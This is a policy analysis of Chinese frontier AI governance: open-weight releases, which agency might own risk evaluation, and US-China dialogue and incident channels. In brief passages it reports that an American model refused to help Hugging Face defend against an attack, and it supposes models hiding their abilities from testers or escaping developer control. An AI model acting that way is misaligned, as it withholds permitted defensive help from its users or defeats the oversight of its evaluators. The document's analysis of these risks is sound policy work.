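### Three explanations of Chinese priorities

AI Frontiers argues that frontier safety is a lower priority for China than AI development and economic growth. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for Sinica Podcast, instead treats safety as a condition of growth. She writes that Xi ranks stability ahead of near-term gains and cares more about AI's long-term development than about racing to build the best model.

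The third explanation is that Chinese officials mean something else by *anquan*, which covers both "safety" and "security", as Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* discusses. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice it means security and control of information. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more hopeful. He agreed that *anquan* had usually meant public safety and social stability, but thought this was beginning to change. They may disagree because Graylin relied on developers and contacts close to the regulators, while Triolo concentrated on the institutes that evaluate models.

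Regulators' actions are better evidence of their priorities than the words they use. If growth always came first, they would relax rules whenever they became expensive. If safety were a condition of growth, they would accept some loss of growth to prevent a disaster. If *anquan* meant only political control, they would spend little effort on dangers unrelated to content.

### The softening of the 2023 rules

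The CAC's draft rules on generative AI of April 2023 are the clearest case of regulators giving way:

| | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final version |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve it |
| Unacceptable answers | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
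| Fines under the rules themselves | Up to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Research without a public service | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| Issued by | CAC | CAC and six other bodies, including the NDRC |

Developers trained the early Chinese models on foreign material, including websites censored in China. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reported that the draft rule on training data would have set Chinese companies back by months.

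Chinese regulators conceded within three months on political content, the danger they care about most, which supports the growth-first account. The NDRC's signature on the final version also fits Sheehan's account of a coordinator brought in to help companies, though it does not prove that the NDRC asked for the changes. But while the CAC gave up the requirements that companies could not meet, it kept its review of public services before launch. That review lets it block a chatbot, a power that officials who cared only about growth would also have given up.

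### Why Beijing allows open weights

Open-weight models are a harder test because a release cannot be undone. Chinese officials have several reasons to accept the risk. The Jamestown Foundation stresses one of them, China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent as much computing power as America. When a company publishes its weights, developers around the world improve the model, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it. Users abroad also come to depend on Chinese technology. By March 2026, other developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen.

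Security is also an argument for openness. A ministry, bank or military unit that holds a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut off access. The Straits Times (2026) reports that Chinese developers also recommend open models to cybersecurity teams, who can inspect and modify them. Kristy Loke, in the same collection as Graylin and Triolo, writes that Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July attack after an American model refused to help.

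Webster infers from the continued releases that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. One reason may be that China trails the American frontier by about six months. If a new kind of danger appears, Americans should encounter it first, which would give Beijing time to stop the next Chinese release. This reasoning depends on Chinese models continuing to trail in every dangerous ability, which is already doubtful. *从技术变革到全球治理* (Zhou Li, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Zhou presents both the score and the publication of the model's weights as national achievements, but the engineers in the power-grid example would treat the same score as a reason to stop.

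Safeguards have also lagged behind capabilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading American models in capability but far behind in safety.

Some Chinese scholars want firmer limits. At a roundtable held by a court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

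- Developers of basic open-source technology would only file it with the government.
- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Core technology affecting national security would normally stay closed.

The scholar Huang Li would forbid companies to publish model weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Her standard might have blocked the release of several models whose weights are already online.

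In mid-2026, the government discussed its own restrictions with AI companies. According to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials considered licences or export limits, possibly for open as well as closed models. They also discussed making the theft or leaking of Chinese model technology an offence under the National Security Law. The second idea would protect trade secrets, so the talks may have been as much about keeping an advantage as preventing attacks. Laboratory leaders told Graylin in July that they had felt no pressure to close their models. He could not tell whether they were uninformed, the ministries disagreed, or officials had something narrower in mind. The narrower plan looks most likely, because the October draft provides automatic licences for open-source releases.

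The talks and the October draft count against the political-control explanation, because a tool for writing malicious code has little to do with censorship. Open-weight policy as a whole fits the other two explanations about equally well, because officials who put growth first would allow the releases, and so would officials who took severe risks seriously but thought the danger was still some way off. The two groups would disagree about a model that was both clearly dangerous and commercially valuable, but Beijing has not yet had to decide such a case in public.

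### Who slows a release, and why

Chinese companies have taken some precautions of their own. Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3, Moonshot placed curbs on Kimi, and ByteDance set up a new safety department in autumn 2026. Schaefer lists a "willingness to slow model releases" among the signs that Beijing is thinking long term, but she gives no example of a release that officials held back. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, eleven days after announcing the model and a day ahead of schedule.

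Keeping a model closed can look like caution when the motive is commercial. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, and Webster thinks this was most likely because it could earn more by selling access through its own cloud. Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8.

Graylin found that developers in the laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance. They followed the government's rules, which they already considered a burden, and gave little attention to loss of control. The content of the rules therefore matters especially, because a company that does little more than what the CAC tests for will prepare carefully for questions about politics and history but may never find out how much its model helps an attacker. Recent steps by DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot show that some companies go beyond the rules, though they are free to stop.

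### Do chip controls make Chinese models less safe?

Several developers told Graylin that American chip controls were partly to blame for weak testing. A laboratory with too few chips must divide them among training its next model, serving customers and testing for dangers, which brings in no money. Engineers also lose time adapting their models to Chinese chips. The developers argued that if the US government really cared about safety, it would allow them more computing power.

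Supporters of the controls reply that slowing Chinese laboratories is the purpose. If the controls delay a dangerous model by a year, testers and defenders gain a year to prepare for it. More chips would not necessarily mean more testing. The same commercial pressure that makes a laboratory neglect safety now would push it to spend new chips on a larger model, and no Chinese rule would prevent this.

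The developers' argument is strongest for tests that need a lot of computing power, such as retraining a large model as an attacker would or running agents for days on copies of real networks. It is weaker for basic checks, because testing a finished model usually takes far less computing power than training it. Concordia AI already monitors dozens of models, and a company that can afford to train one of them can afford to run similar tests. Chinese regulators could also address the computing shortage by requiring every frontier developer to reserve computing time for safety tests, so that no company fell behind its domestic rivals by running them.

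## Which institution is most likely to own frontier-model risk evaluation?

The CAC is the institution most likely to own frontier-model risk evaluation, because it already runs the only compulsory review of AI services before launch and guides the committee that writes the tests. It would probably have to share the work. Institutes such as CAICT would run many of the tests, the security ministries would judge cyber risks, and the NDRC would bring in the economic ministries. Confidence in this forecast is only moderate, because no Chinese law or official has publicly given the job to anyone.

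### Does the expertise-authority gap still hold?

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* defines the expertise-authority gap as a situation in which the people who know most about testing models often lack legal or political power, while the agencies with power lack specialists in frontier models. These agencies also often have not used their power as part of a wider policy on these models. Leaders can therefore agree that a danger is serious while no one below them can define a threshold, measure a model against it and make a company comply with the result.

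Asia Society also says that China's testing institutes appeared to lack the working ties with cybersecurity bodies, biosecurity bodies and the police that they would need to test models under classified conditions. It adds that Chinese testers did not work as closely with AI developers as the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does with American ones.

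The gap between testing and regulatory authority has narrowed from both sides since that analysis appeared in July 2026. CAICT has described its own tests in which models attacked real systems, and DeepSeek has paid Concordia AI for an independent assessment. The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) has begun registering exports of AI technology, and the NDRC has promised safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. But no rule yet ties decisions to test results, and MOFCOM, which runs the newest checkpoint, has no publicly known model testers.

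The CAC has less of a gap to fill than other agencies. It can already block a chatbot, and it has technical bodies that write and review tests. It lacks a mandate to look for severe risks and the right to examine a model before its weights are published. The government could grant both with a new rule, which would be quicker than building a new testing body.

The gap also depends on the danger, and it is smaller for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Several state bodies already employ people to find software flaws, but a regulator evaluating biological weapons risk would have to bring together model testers and pathogen specialists who, as far as the public record shows, do not yet work together.

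### One model, from the laboratory to the internet

Suppose the company in the power-grid example finishes training its model in December 2026 and, despite its engineers' findings, still plans to publish the weights. Under current rules, the release would go roughly like this:

| Stage | Who would learn of the danger | Who could test the model | Who could stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | The engineers, and the ethics committee if they report it | The company or an evaluator it hires | Management or the ethics committee |
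| Internal use | Probably nobody else | The same | The same |
| Export registration | MOFCOM might learn what the technology does, but not how it performed in tests | The procedure assigns no tester | MOFCOM, by informal pressure |
| Filing a chatbot, if the company offers one in China | The CAC, if the company mentions the danger or officials ask | The CAC and testing bodies, mainly for content | The CAC can block the chatbot, but not the download |
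| Publication of the weights | Anyone who examines the model | CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, foreign researchers and attackers | Nobody can recall the copies |

Only the company would have both the test results and a clear power to stop the release. MOST would learn of the danger only if the company put the project on the list of sensitive research.

Officials may know more than the formal procedures suggest. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the July talks on restricting foreign access also covered unreleased models. The companies in those talks included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. Officials could ask such companies what they were about to publish, but might overlook a smaller laboratory with an unexpectedly dangerous model.

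The company would first have to tell the government about the release at export registration. The draft list of restricted technologies includes AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, so a careful company would probably register, although the published announcement describes no approval step.

The final export catalogue would have more legal force, but open-source releases have been promised an automatic licence, so the outcome for this model would depend on whether it fell under a ban.

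The draft export controls probably would not cover a model just because it has dangerous capabilities. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft bans exports of the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. These criteria concern a model's training data and its users, so a model trained on public code could be extremely good at hacking and still fall outside both bans.

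The proposed ban on AI that generates malicious code comes closer to requiring model evaluation. MOFCOM's spokesperson said most of the listed technologies have specific technical indicators. If the final catalogue defined this item by what a model can do, someone would have to measure that capability, but the spokesperson did not say who.

The draft also does not cover technology that is already public. Once one company publishes a model that can attack power grids, a second company could argue that its model contains nothing new. The success of that argument would depend on how broadly officials defined "technology", but each release could make the next one harder to stop.

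After publication, the CAC could refuse to register Chinese chatbots built on the model, and the police could pursue anyone who used it in an attack. The most useful remaining step would be to repair the grid software, which the engineers' findings would have helped with weeks earlier.

### The test, the decision and the coordination

Overseeing frontier AI safety involves three jobs, which different bodies could do. The owner of testing decides what to measure, who measures it and which results are too dangerous. The owner of the release decision can delay or forbid a release and is accountable for the consequences. The owner of coordination makes sure that the testers, the security services and the economic ministries are all consulted, and takes disagreements to the leadership.

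China already divides the work this way for chatbots, with TC260 owning the test and the CAC owning the decision.

Elite politics also suggests that responsibility will be divided. Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design" and argues that Xi has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders instead of putting all of AI under one chain of command. Cai Qi oversees cyberspace, Ding Xuexiang has overseen planning and science, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees industry. If that reading is right, Xi would have a reason not to give any one of them control of testing, decision-making and coordination.

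### Six arrangements compared

On public evidence, the six main candidates compare as follows on the five functions of frontier governance:

| Arrangement | Technical evaluation | Security review | Industrial policy | Diplomacy | Political authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC, TC260 and CNCERT | Partial: strong on content, growing on cyber | Partial | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| NDRC-led interagency system | Weak | Partial: can invite the security ministries | Strong | Partial | Strong |
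| CSTC with MOST | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| MIIT with CAICT | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak | Partial |
| Public-security and state-security ministries | Probably strong on cyber, unknown elsewhere | Strong | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| New agency or empowered CnAISDA member | Strong if it absorbs existing testers | Weak at first | Weak | Partial | None until a law or the leadership grants it |

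No institution in the table is strong on every criterion. The CAC, the NDRC and the CSTC have access to top leaders but would need testers from other institutions. MIIT and the CnAISDA members have their own testers, but someone more powerful would have to act on bad test results.

### The CAC with TC260 and CNCERT

The CAC could have TC260 add cyber and weapons tests to the standard for public AI services, and CNCERT could check the cyber results. This arrangement would require the fewest changes. TC260's working group on AI safety already includes institutes tied to MIIT and both security ministries.

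The group's chair, Zhou Bowen, is also an asset. In November 2024, Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* named him among the people who might help run a national institute if China created one. The CAC's standards committee has since recruited him.

The CAC is also well placed to warn China's top leaders about security threats. Cai Qi heads the commission above it and has a position on the Central National Security Commission, and Asia Society expects its threat assessments to reach the leadership quickly.

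Sheehan considers the CAC and its subordinate bodies the best Chinese counterpart for talks on mandatory testing of frontier models. He also thinks TC260's new group is likely to play a key role in how China deals with frontier risks. He does not predict that the CAC will decide which weights a company may publish.

The main obstacle to the CAC taking this role is its lack of power over models released only as downloads. A further problem is that its officials have spent years judging what a model says, while judging what it could help an attacker do requires different staff, secure computers and much longer tests. CNCERT could supply some of these resources for evaluating cyberattack risks, but those for biological risks would have to come from elsewhere.

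### An NDRC-led interagency system

The NDRC's advantage is its ability to bring other institutions together. Sheehan calls it a "super ministry" that attracts talented officials and has great power over funding. According to Asia Society, its AI work seems to rely on task forces that borrow staff from other ministries and local planning commissions. That format would suit a release review, because the NDRC could assemble testers, intelligence officers and industry officials for two weeks and then send a recommendation to higher authorities.

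The NDRC may already have a base for this. Asia Society mentions a reported leading group on semiconductors whose office is in the NDRC. The office has an AI section under Huang Ru, a microelectronics specialist and NDRC vice-chair. This could be the source of the rumour Sheehan heard that a vice-chair runs a working group on AI, though neither account confirms the other.

The NDRC has no model testers of its own, and its AI work concentrates on data centres and industrial policy. Its adoption targets would also conflict with any advice to block a release. A temporary task force would struggle to build up experience, because its members return to their old jobs and different people might evaluate the next model.

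Sheehan favours the NDRC as a counterpart for broad talks on AI policy and as a possible head of China's delegation, which supports giving it the coordinating role. Neither he nor Asia Society expects the NDRC to run the tests.

### The CSTC with MOST

The CSTC could come to own risk evaluation by expanding a local experiment, a route its critics tend to overlook. Asia Society describes the commission as a coordinator that picks local policy experiments and spreads the successful ones through MOST and provincial science committees. Beijing and Shanghai both have AI safety institutes. If either city made severe-risk testing compulsory for its developers, the CSTC could turn the experiment into a national programme.

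MOST would still need another body to enforce the programme, because it has no inspectors for AI companies. Sheehan sees MOST mainly as an adviser and funder, and does not propose it as a regulator.

### MIIT with CAICT

CAICT probably has the best public record of any state body that tests models, and it began arguing for evaluation early. In a June 2024 report, CAICT called AI a "sword of Damocles", according to Elmgren and Guest. The report cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's concern about an AI takeover to explain why China needed an evaluation regime. Elmgren and Guest suggested CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory as partners for foreign institutes that wanted to discuss how to test whether models can help with biological weapons.

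MIIT could therefore begin sooner than most rivals. It also knows the companies and could tell them how to fix a problem instead of only forbidding a release. But it would be evaluating an industry it exists to promote. It has less direct access to the top leadership than the CAC, because Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who oversees it, sits on the Politburo but not its Standing Committee.

A sensible compromise would be for CAICT to run the tests and send the results directly to another agency as well as to MIIT. The ministry would keep its institute and its influence, but it could not quietly set aside a finding it disliked.

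### The public-security and state-security ministries

The two security ministries have different jobs, and a dangerous cyber model would concern both.

The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and helps protect critical infrastructure. Its 11th Bureau, the Cybersecurity Protection Bureau, regulates the security of company networks under a graded protection system, which sets stricter requirements for more important networks. In the power-grid example, the ministry would be well placed to find out which operators used the vulnerable software and press them to fix it. Asia Society reports that the ministry increasingly focuses on weaknesses in AI systems and the risks of deploying them, which overlaps with the CAC's work.

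The Ministry of State Security already takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. It would be better placed than the police to judge whether a foreign intelligence service already had capabilities similar to a model's, and therefore how much releasing the model would change.

The United States offers a model for putting national security agencies in the lead. Its June 2026 executive order put them in charge of a classified cyber benchmark, in coordination with CAISI. According to Asia Society, the secrecy is partly because a published threshold could reveal sensitive information about cyber operations. Chinese officials would have the same concern, and a closed review by the security ministries would fit how they usually work.

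As a spy agency, however, the Ministry of State Security would have a conflict of interest. A model that finds unknown flaws is useful for espionage as well as defence, so the ministry might prefer to keep the flaws secret and use them. Asia Society notes that America's National Security Agency has both an offensive and a defensive mission. The police ministry would have more reason to want the flaws repaired, which is an argument for including both ministries in any review.

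If the ministries kept their reasons for rejecting a model secret, its developer would not know what to fix and other developers could not learn from the case. The ministries know how to find software flaws, but that is poor preparation for judging whether a model could help someone culture a pathogen or is hiding its abilities from testers.

Neither Sheehan nor Asia Society predicts that the security ministries will own all of frontier evaluation. Minister Chen Yixin's call for stronger security reviews shows that his ministry wants a role. The security ministries seem more likely to gain a right to be consulted on models with strong hacking ability, or to veto their release, than to gain general control.

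### A new agency or an empowered institute

A new agency could be free of adoption targets, censorship work and espionage. Asia Society thinks the US-China dialogue could force China to consolidate its testing in a smaller, empowered group of CnAISDA members. It also favors this outcome, so its prediction is partly a hope. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT would be the obvious choices for that group.

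Rivalry has prevented this before. Elmgren and Guest recount that, in the competition that ended with CnAISDA, the Beijing institute abbreviated its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted Britain's AI Safety Institute in October 2024. Contacts told Sheehan that parts of the bureaucracy competed too.

In 2024, Elmgren and Guest saw two further obstacles. China might not want to appear to copy an institution designed by Britain and America, and it risked embarrassment if it built one and the others then excluded it. These concerns matter much less for a domestic regulator than for a body meant to represent China abroad, because a regulator would not need a Western name or an invitation from other countries.

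CnAISDA may become less important. In 2025, Geopolitechs predicted that the planned world AI organization, now called WAICO, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. If that happens, a government looking for testers would have even more reason to go directly to CnAISDA's member institutes.

China might create a new body without making it independent, as it did with the National Data Administration. That agency belongs to the NDRC, but its first director came from the CAC, an appointment that Sheehan suggests may have been a political compromise. A frontier AI office could likewise begin inside the CAC or the NDRC, with staff from the agencies that had wanted to run it.

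Governments often create new regulators after a shock. Asia Society cites the 2008 financial crisis as an example. A serious attack using a Chinese open-weight model could make a separate agency much more likely, because existing agencies would share the blame.

### The Commerce Ministry's shortcut

MOFCOM could end up making some decisions about frontier-model risk through export controls, though it is not an obvious choice to evaluate models. According to Gradient Flow, the options under discussion in mid-2026 ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Under the strictest option, MOFCOM could block an open-weight release that no other regulator had authority over.

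FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) notes that American officials took a similar shortcut in June 2026, when they placed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, but had removed the controls by early July. Export law can work quickly, but it gives officials no way to determine how dangerous a model is or when a restriction should end.

It would also leave a large gap, because a company barred from publishing a model's weights abroad could still use the model internally or sell it to Chinese customers, and the power grid most exposed to those customers would be China's own. Asia Society adds that in sensitive cases the NDRC and other bodies that outrank MOFCOM can intervene. MOFCOM's spokesperson said the ministry consulted research institutes, industry groups and major companies on its draft catalogue. MOFCOM would need a more permanent arrangement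 with testers if it had to judge individual models.

### A ranking, with its confidence

Suppose that by the end of 2028 China requires developers to test frontier models for severe risks, and that one of the six arrangements leads the work. These are rough odds for each:

| Rank | Arrangement | Odds | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAC with TC260 and CNCERT | 45% | Already has a compulsory procedure and a way to write new tests |
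| 2 | NDRC-led interagency system | 20% | Can bring powerful ministries together and is prominent in the push for an AI law |
| 3 | New agency or empowered CnAISDA member | 12% | Fits some scholars' drafts and becomes likelier after a disaster |
| 4 | MIIT with CAICT | 10% | Has the testers, but also the promotional duties |
| 5 | Security ministries | 8% | Essential for cyber risks, but too narrow for the rest |
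| 6 | CSTC with MOST | 5% | Has high rank, but has been moving away from routine regulation |

The order of the lower four could easily change. The CAC's lead over the NDRC is firmer because it is based on published rules and a working procedure, while much of the evidence for the NDRC's influence is private. Even so, the CAC is slightly more likely to lose the top position than to keep it.

Confidence is higher for some jobs than for others:

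- **Writing the tests:** TC260, with high confidence. MIIT's own standards committee is the main rival.
- **Running the tests:** CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, probably with security-ministry centres for cyber risks. Confidence is moderate, because the government could also build a new laboratory.
- **Deciding on public services:** the CAC, with high confidence.
- **Deciding on open weights:** the CAC or MOFCOM, with low confidence. The CAC has the better testing system, and MOFCOM has the closer legal tool.
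- **Coordinating ministries:** the NDRC, with moderate confidence. A dispute over a very important model would probably go beyond it to the Standing Committee.

If this division is right, the company in the power-grid example would give its model to a designated laboratory, which would use a TC260 test and share any cyber findings with the security ministries. The CAC or MOFCOM would then issue the decision. This could work if the law set a deadline and required the laboratory to report to the decision-maker. Without these rules, the company could wait months while each agency asked another to go first, or it could publish the model before any of them acted.

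### Signs that would change the ranking

The most important sign would be a comprehensive AI law that names an authority. If a draft gave enforcement to the NDRC or a new agency, that body would immediately become the most likely to own frontier-model risk evaluation. A law that only told "relevant departments" to supervise AI within their own duties would favour the CAC, because it already has a procedure it could extend.

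A compulsory pre-release test for weapons or cyber risks would be almost as informative. If a revised standard for chatbot filings included the test, the CAC would become a more likely owner. A State Council regulation that also covered downloadable models would show which agency makes the harder decision of whether to allow their release, especially if it gave one agency the right to demand unreleased weights.

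Several smaller signs could appear earlier:

- The final export catalogue defines a banned AI technology by measured ability, or drops the automatic licence for open-source releases. Either change would strengthen MOFCOM and whichever laboratory did the measuring.
- The government gives CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory a budget for secure testing and tells companies to cooperate with it.
- Either security ministry co-signs a rule on model evaluation, or a developer discloses that it has given one of them access before a release.
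- The NDRC publishes the membership and duties of an AI working group.
- A city requires local developers to pass a severe-risk test, and the CSTC or MOST promotes the experiment nationally.

An emergency would provide better evidence than any of these. If a Chinese model caused serious damage, the agency that obtained the developer's records, ordered new tests and told other companies to delay releases would have a strong claim to run frontier-model risk evaluation permanently.

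## What does divided responsibility mean for international coordination?

Foreign governments can reach general understandings on AI with China's leaders, but there is no single Chinese body with which they can agree on a test or a release threshold. In September 2026 the United States and China set up an AI dialogue and agreed to open a channel for incidents. Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, led the Chinese side at the only round of official talks that both governments have confirmed. Neither government has announced who would respond to an alert sent through the channel.

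### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sheehan lists the Chinese participants in the order of China's own readout: the Foreign Ministry, MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, a Party body. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation. The National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the US delegation, which Sheehan believes also included officials from the Commerce Department. The two sides announced no agreement.

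In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The understanding suited both governments because each already has a clear chain of command for nuclear weapons. A similar promise about releasing AI models would have to bind private companies and, in China, the several agencies that share power over them.

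The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society blames this on the generalist diplomats and security officials who staffed it, who had neither technical capacity nor authority over models. That explanation fits the American delegation better than the Chinese one, which included four agencies that deal with AI domestically, though none of them was responsible for the channel.

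Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China announced the new dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington had issued no matching statement by July. Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, had reportedly helped arrange the dialogue with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sheehan thought the NDRC or the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control would probably lead the Chinese delegation. Sheehan also named He Lifeng as Bessent's most logical counterpart, and He Lifeng did take that role.

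### A dialogue inside the trade talks

On 7 September, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning to confirm that an AI dialogue would take place within weeks. She replied only that the two sides were in touch, ifeng reported. On 20 September, He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence, at the end of its account of the trade talks. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

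MOFCOM then described the New York session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description is consistent with the earlier Geneva talks, which the Foreign Ministry had led under a different arrangement.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The two governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and a communication channel for incidents. Their accounts of this and the other 2026 summits differ:

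| Summit | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No statement on the dialogue by July | A new AI dialogue, as a formal outcome |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange "by" November | An "AI" dialogue, with the next exchange "in" November |
| Shenzhen, November | Agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions | Xi's call for both countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control |

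ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September texts. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. Trump applies the term to AI in general, so the difference is probably only in vocabulary. A more serious problem is that the White House fact sheet does not define "incident", an omission Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

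Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that officials counted New York as the first. The Foreign Ministry did not clarify this when a reporter asked on 8 October when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao advised asking the "competent department". Wallstreetcn did not name the department in its report of her answer.

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that work on the dialogue had begun. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the Shenzhen summit to advance it and the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government seems to have announced a separate November session for officials.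 The governments may have counted the leaders' meeting as the session, held one privately or missed the date.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first applied the agreement to "any military decisions" and then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version might allow a small drone to choose its own target.

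China's readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI. It has one sentence on AI, presented as Xi's view of what the two countries should do. The two accounts are compatible, because keeping AI under human control could cover weapons. But it would be hard to hold one side to an understanding that only the other has described, in a television interview. The Chinese military would have to carry it out, and neither MOFCOM nor the Foreign Ministry directs the military.

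BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Xinhua's readout does not use that phrase, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The leaders also left their main technology dispute, over AI chips and export controls, unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. After the meeting, Bessent said that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using.

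A clear benefit of holding the AI dialogue inside the trade talks is that He Lifeng and Bessent meet often and can reach their presidents quickly. A fourth Trump–Xi meeting is also due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. But either side could delay safety work to gain something on tariffs or chips. The arrangement also puts the dialogue under officials who do not test or regulate models.

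### Counterparts that do not match

CAISI, the government's testing centre, is the natural technical participant on the American side. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models, but these agreements are voluntary and CAISI cannot stop a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations.

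CAISI's closest Chinese equivalent is CnAISDA, a network that runs no tests of its own. CAISI could meet Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT instead, but neither can speak for the CAC. Asia Society says that US officials, including those from CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety specialists by mid-2026, so the two sides would also start with little personal trust.

The problem differs by subject:

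| Subject | American bodies | Possible Chinese counterparts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | CAISI | CAC and TC260, with a testing institute | CAISI tests but does not regulate; the CAC regulates but has tested mainly for content |
| Cyberattacks | The cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency | CNCERT and the two security ministries | Each side suspects the other of hacking it |
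| Nuclear and biological misuse | The Energy Department and its laboratories | No publicly known body that tests models for this | China would have to assemble a team |
| Principles and treaties | State Department | Foreign Ministry | Diplomats cannot promise what regulators will do |

Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place for the US and China to start, because neither government wants these capabilities to spread to others. Cyber risks are harder to discuss, given American complaints about Chinese hacking of critical infrastructure and the copying of US models. But China's state bodies are better prepared to test for cyber risks than for biological ones.

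The Foreign Ministry can explain Chinese policy abroad and negotiate principles. The head of its Department of Arms Control has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. According to Asia Society, the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the CAC, the NDRC, MIIT or the military. It relies heavily on outside expertise, such as that of Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua University.

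A Foreign Ministry delegation could agree that nobody should publish a model able to shut down a power grid. Other agencies would have to decide which models that covered and find a legal way to prevent their publication. The CAC could answer more of those questions than the Foreign Ministry could, but Sheehan believes it has little experience discussing technical rules with foreign officials. He suggests that the CAC lead a working group on testing while someone else leads the delegation as a whole.

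### What an incident channel would need

On 17 November, public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Suppose that the company in the power-grid example has published its model, and criminals use it to attack an American utility. For a warning to be useful, the two governments would need to do the following:

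1. **Agree on what to report.** The United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. TC260's emergency guidelines allow large-scale misinformation to count as a top-level incident, but American officials would not expect a call about rumours. A short list of events, such as an AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure, would work better than either general formula.
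2. **Find out that something has happened.** In this case the utility would notice. If a model escaped its developer's control inside a Chinese laboratory, the government might not know, because the CAC's rules on generative AI do not require developers to report such events during research. American developers' cooperation with CAISI is voluntary as well.
3. **Reach someone who understands the message.** The recipient would need to know within hours which model was involved, how the attack worked and which other systems were exposed.
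4. **Act on the warning.** The CAC could suspend a hosted version of the model. The police could look for the attackers and tell Chinese grid operators to repair the same flaw.
5. **Reply.** A Chinese official would need permission to share what the developer and testers had found. If that permission had to come from a senior leader each time, the answer could arrive too late to help.

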